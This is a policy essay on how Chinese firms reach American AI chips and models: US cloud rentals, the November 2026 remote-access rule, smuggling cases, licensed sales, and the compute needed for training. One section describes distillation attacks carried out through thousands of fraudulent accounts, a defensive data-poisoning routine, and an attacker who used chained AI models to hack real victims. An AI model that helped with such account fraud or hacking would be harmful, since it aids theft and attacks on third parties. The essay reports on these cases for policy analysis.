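Chinese companies also rent chips on American soil. About 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers in the United States, according to the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative cited in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). ByteDance probably accounts for most of that share. The center expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000. At Abilene's 3 kilowatts per chip, 60,000 chips would need 180 megawatts.

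These rentals are legal because export controls apply to exports, and chips that Nvidia sells to a company in the United States for use there stay in the country, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese firm. A customer who uses those chips from Beijing receives only the results. Tan writes that the bureau has few tools to restrict this, but can attach conditions to chips that go to a foreign data center.

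The access claim has a serious problem because a Chinese company can pay to use an American cluster. The rules that would limit such a customer at a cluster in Malaysia do not apply to a cluster in Virginia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. That is nearly true of training a model, but the provider can end a renter's access, and an army can't rely on a rented server for weapons that must work without a connection. A company that trains a model on rented chips can still copy the weights to its own hardware and run the model there after the lease ends.

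American agencies can see more of what renters do when a cluster is in the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. The providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, but they have the technical means to. Tan thinks the risk of being monitored is the most likely reason Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. If so, American jurisdiction already deters some of them. Some of ByteDance's American chips may be unrelated to Chinese AI research, since it still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's business in the United States.

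### Rules for cloud customers

The government has tried several times to control rentals.

| Measure | Effect on rentals in the United States | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule, proposed in 2024 | Cloud providers would check who trains AI on their servers | Never put into force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department require licenses | Passed the House, but not law |
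| Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026 | Providers could report suspected misuse | Not law |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | None | In force for data centers abroad |

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Shah and Feldman call it "effectively dead".

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by defining remote use of a chip as an export. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. In May 2026, Tan described the revised version as having support from both parties and opposition from industry and foreign governments. It was not among the three chip measures that Bloomberg reported in the December defense bill, and Rogelberg wrote on December 9 that renting in the United States was still legal. Passing the act would not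 by itself end remote rental, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would still have to write the licensing rules.

The Cloud Security Act is milder. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report customers they suspect of working for foreign adversaries. Providers could still choose not to investigate their customers, or not to report a large one for fear of losing its business.

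A November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a company to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center abroad if the company knows that the center will rent a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The bureau decides case by case rather than banning these exports outright. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which could matter a great deal to ByteDance.

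Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data center could rent about 760 of them to Chinese customers before reaching the threshold. The bureau counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large rental among connected buildings. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would far exceed it.

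The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers already renting above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

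The rule requires a license for an export or a transfer in a foreign country, so it appears not to cover data centers in the United States, although one passage refers to data centers "wherever located". The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's target as data centers "in third countries".

Tan warned in May against closing only the foreign route, because Chinese firms could then turn to data centers in the United States. The November rule creates that incentive. It is too early to tell whether the firms will respond, and fear of American surveillance may deter them.

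Cloud controls in general could deprive the United States of a source of intelligence and lead China to retaliate by withholding rare-earth magnets, of which it makes 93 percent. Tan also argues that Washington can use this lever only once, so using it early would leave less to threaten with in a crisis. Enforcement would be hard too, because a customer can hide behind shell companies, disguise its location or spread one training run over several providers. The argument for cloud controls is that they would make policy consistent, since a license requirement for chips achieves much less if a company that is refused a license can rent the same chips the next day.

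### Smuggled chips

Lohn told the congressional commission in April that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median would be more chips than any single American cluster had at the time. The range is wide because participants hide the trade, which makes it hard to measure.

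On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, to a case involving employees of the American server maker Super Micro, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao used his own companies to conceal orders for Chinese customers and for Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the group set up replica servers to satisfy American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. Some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, and one of Shao's companies develops parts for missiles and radar. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Rogelberg reports that Megaspeed is suspected of funneling at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

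Four federal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 involve smaller sums, about $974 million in all. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts 11 people charged and two guilty pleas. The cases followed a similar pattern, in which a front company bought the chips legally from an American supplier, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the chips on to China. One front was a real estate company in Tampa, Florida.

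The smugglers in these cases diverted chips on their way to data centers, some of which didn't exist. A chip already running in a large cluster is harder to divert. It sits in a heavy rack, connected to thousands of other chips, and a tenant would notice if it stopped working. A thief would also have to get it out of the country. So a chip installed in Ohio is probably safer from smugglers than one in a warehouse in Malaysia.

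Much of that safety comes from the operator, however, since Amazon would notice a missing rack in Abu Dhabi too. Building in the United States also lets investigators get a warrant and inspect the cluster themselves, instead of relying on an inspection that the host or the buyer has arranged.

Placing chips in the United States doesn't guarantee that adversaries can't get them, either. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had sold or leased them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The protection also weakens when the owner replaces its chips, after an assumed four years in the Carnegie model, because the old chips can still be useful to a buyer who can't get new ones.

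Exporters are already supposed to find out who will ultimately use their chips. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, points to remaining gaps among resellers and recommends stricter checks on them. Its examples of Chinese buyers include a university that had awarded a contract for a facial recognition server. Pilz told Rogelberg that the new license requirements in Southeast Asia would probably push smugglers toward Japan, Taiwan and Europe, which advocates of building clusters in the United States usually count as safe.

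### Licensed sales

China can also buy some chips openly, such as the Nvidia H200. The case-by-case policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in January 2026 includes checks on the customer and caps exports to China at half of what American customers receive. Building more American clusters with the same chips would therefore increase the number that could go to China.

Few chips moved this way at first. Lohn testified that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the Senate in April that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn's view was that Beijing wanted to support its own chipmakers, even if that meant shortages. By December, Rogelberg was describing the H200 as one of the chips Chinese companies had settled for while they looked for ways to use the more powerful Blackwells.

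In the first months, the Chinese government seems to have done more than the American one to limit licensed sales, though either government could change its policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as split between making deals with China and enforcing strict controls, and predicts something in between. These policies are unrelated to where American companies put their own clusters.

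### Copying models through customer accounts

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires only a customer account. If the answers include worked solutions, the new model can learn some of the original's problem-solving skill as well as its facts. The new model's developer never sees the original's weights, and the two models may have completely different designs.

According to Lohn, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have all accused Chinese developers of doing this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed count, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China,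 so the developers had to disguise who was using the accounts.

The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might have. A data center that sends out a billion replies a day would send 16 million in 23 minutes. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of model weights for months would therefore do nothing against distillation.

DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. In 2025, its researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. That answer doesn't address Anthropic's later count, and outsiders can't check either side's records. The American companies also have a commercial interest in portraying cheaper rivals as copies.

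Even if the counts are right, they measure how much Chinese developers took, not how much it helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text compared with what a frontier model trains on, although well-chosen examples can teach a model more than the same amount of ordinary training text. A developer still needs its own chips and engineers, and a capable model to start from.

Lohn was unsure whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. A bill introduced in the Senate in April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, might help, but he doubted it was strong enough. AI companies can defend themselves by closing suspicious accounts or hiding a model's reasoning. Lohn noted that code leaked from Anthropic included a routine for feeding bad data to models being trained to copy its product. The surest defense is to keep a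 model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but then the company can't sell it.

An adversary may not need its own copy of a model. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models to hack real victims, linking about 20 AI models with different tasks. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. The location of the servers made no difference to the attack, which fits the phrase "gaining access to, and using" in Biden's order better than most of the cases in this section.

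### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put it about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Raschka calculated these lags from the benchmark scores of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many companies. A three-month lag means that the open model is about as good as the best closed models were three months earlier. The scores combine several kinds of ability, so an open model can be close overall but much weaker at something that matters to an army or a spy agency. Epoch AI looked at cybersecurity alone and found a longer lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

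Models can improve a lot in six or seven months. In AISI's tests, they went from beating a weakly defended network to beating the hardest one in eight months, so an attacker with a seven-month-old model would be far less capable than one with the latest model.

Neither estimate counts unreleased models. American developers use their newest systems internally before selling them, so their real lead is probably longer than three months. Chinese companies may hold models back too. But for models already on sale, secrecy can keep equivalent capabilities from adversaries for at most the length of the public gap. Guarding the weights of a model that was the best in August achieves little if China has an equivalent in November.

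Most "independent development" in China also depends on American hardware. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. The developers of the others had bought, smuggled or rented American hardware. Export controls therefore matter more to China's progress than the location of American clusters, and this dependence is one reason to expect the gap to grow if the November rule works. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, forecasts a lead of nine months in such a future.

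Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a platform to reach more users. For example, a new data center in Texas may run Kimi as readily as Claude for its customers.

### How small a training run can be

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This complicates the assumption, made by supporters of building at home, that frontier AI needs enormous sites that adversaries would struggle to match.

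A reasonable round figure for a Blackwell chip is 10^15 useful operations per second, more than twice what an H100 would usually perform. Ten thousand such chips would perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. At 3 kilowatts each, they would need 30 megawatts, one-fortieth of Abilene's planned power.

The table applies the same assumption to several real clusters and rentals.

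| Chips | Renter or site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | INF Tech, in Indonesia | 7 megawatts | 503 days |
| 10,000 | Worked example | 30 megawatts | 116 days |
| 15,000 | Tencent, in Japan | 45 megawatts | 77 days |
| 60,000 | ByteDance, in the United States (estimate) | 180 megawatts | 19 days |
| 400,000 | Stargate Abilene, when complete | 1,200 megawatts | 3 days |

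Training a new frontier model on INF Tech's chips would take too long to be practical, which agrees with Tan's view that they are enough to adjust a frontier model but not to train a new one. Tencent's chips would be enough to train one. Actual training times could be longer, because some rented chips are in separate buildings or busy with other work, and because very large clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

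By this calculation, a competent company can train a model like most of the Claudes of 2026 with less than a tenth of a gigawatt. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reached a similar conclusion from the number of chips in China. It judged that China, despite a large overall disadvantage, had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 GPUs at xAI's site in Memphis.

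The usual reply is that experiments and failed approaches use far more compute than the final training run. If the whole effort took ten times as much compute as the final run, it would last 29 days with 400,000 chips but more than three years with 10,000, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress.

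A company probably needs gigawatts of power to stay at the frontier, since it has to discover each improvement before anyone else and then serve millions of customers. But it doesn't need all that power at one site, and a follower needs far less. Once a Chinese developer learns from a published paper, a former employee or a stolen file which methods worked, it can skip many of the failed experiments.

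The number of GPUs needed to train a frontier model may also rise. CSIS expects it to be in the millions in 2030 if current trends continue. Ten thousand rented chips would then be almost useless for training such a model, and even ByteDance's American rentals would be far too few.

### The gap in total compute

Supporters of the buildout can argue more persuasively from how many copies of a model a country can run than from the size of its training runs. A copied model still needs chips, and a country with more chips can run more copies. If AI systems do a growing share of research, software development and military planning, the number of copies could matter as much as their quality. On this view, domestic clusters increase American compute while export controls hold back China's, so the gap in compute can widen even when individual models leak.

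The counts by country are consistent with this. In May 2025, the United States had about five times China's share of AI cluster performance, so it could have run about five copies of the same model for every copy China ran, if both countries had used their clusters in the same way.

A single copy of a powerful model is enough to create some dangers. An adversary who stole a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could attack many targets with a few hundred chips, and a terrorist group seeking help with a biological weapon would need even fewer. The advantage in total compute matters more in a long contest between economies or armies.

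Counts by location can also exaggerate the gap, because they include a rented chip in the total of the country where it is located. The 60,000 chips that ByteDance, a Chinese company, uses in the United States count as American compute. China is also thought to rent the equivalent of a million H100s, mostly in third countries, which its companies can use but which don't count toward its share.

The argument also doesn't depend much on building in the United States. An American company that builds a cluster in Finland adds as much to the gap as one that builds in Ohio, if it keeps the chips from smugglers and chooses its customers carefully. The case for building in the United States is strongest if allied countries can't enforce those conditions, and the deal in Norway suggests that some hadn't tried. For now, though, the federal government has a rule against large Chinese rentals in Norway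 but not in Ohio.
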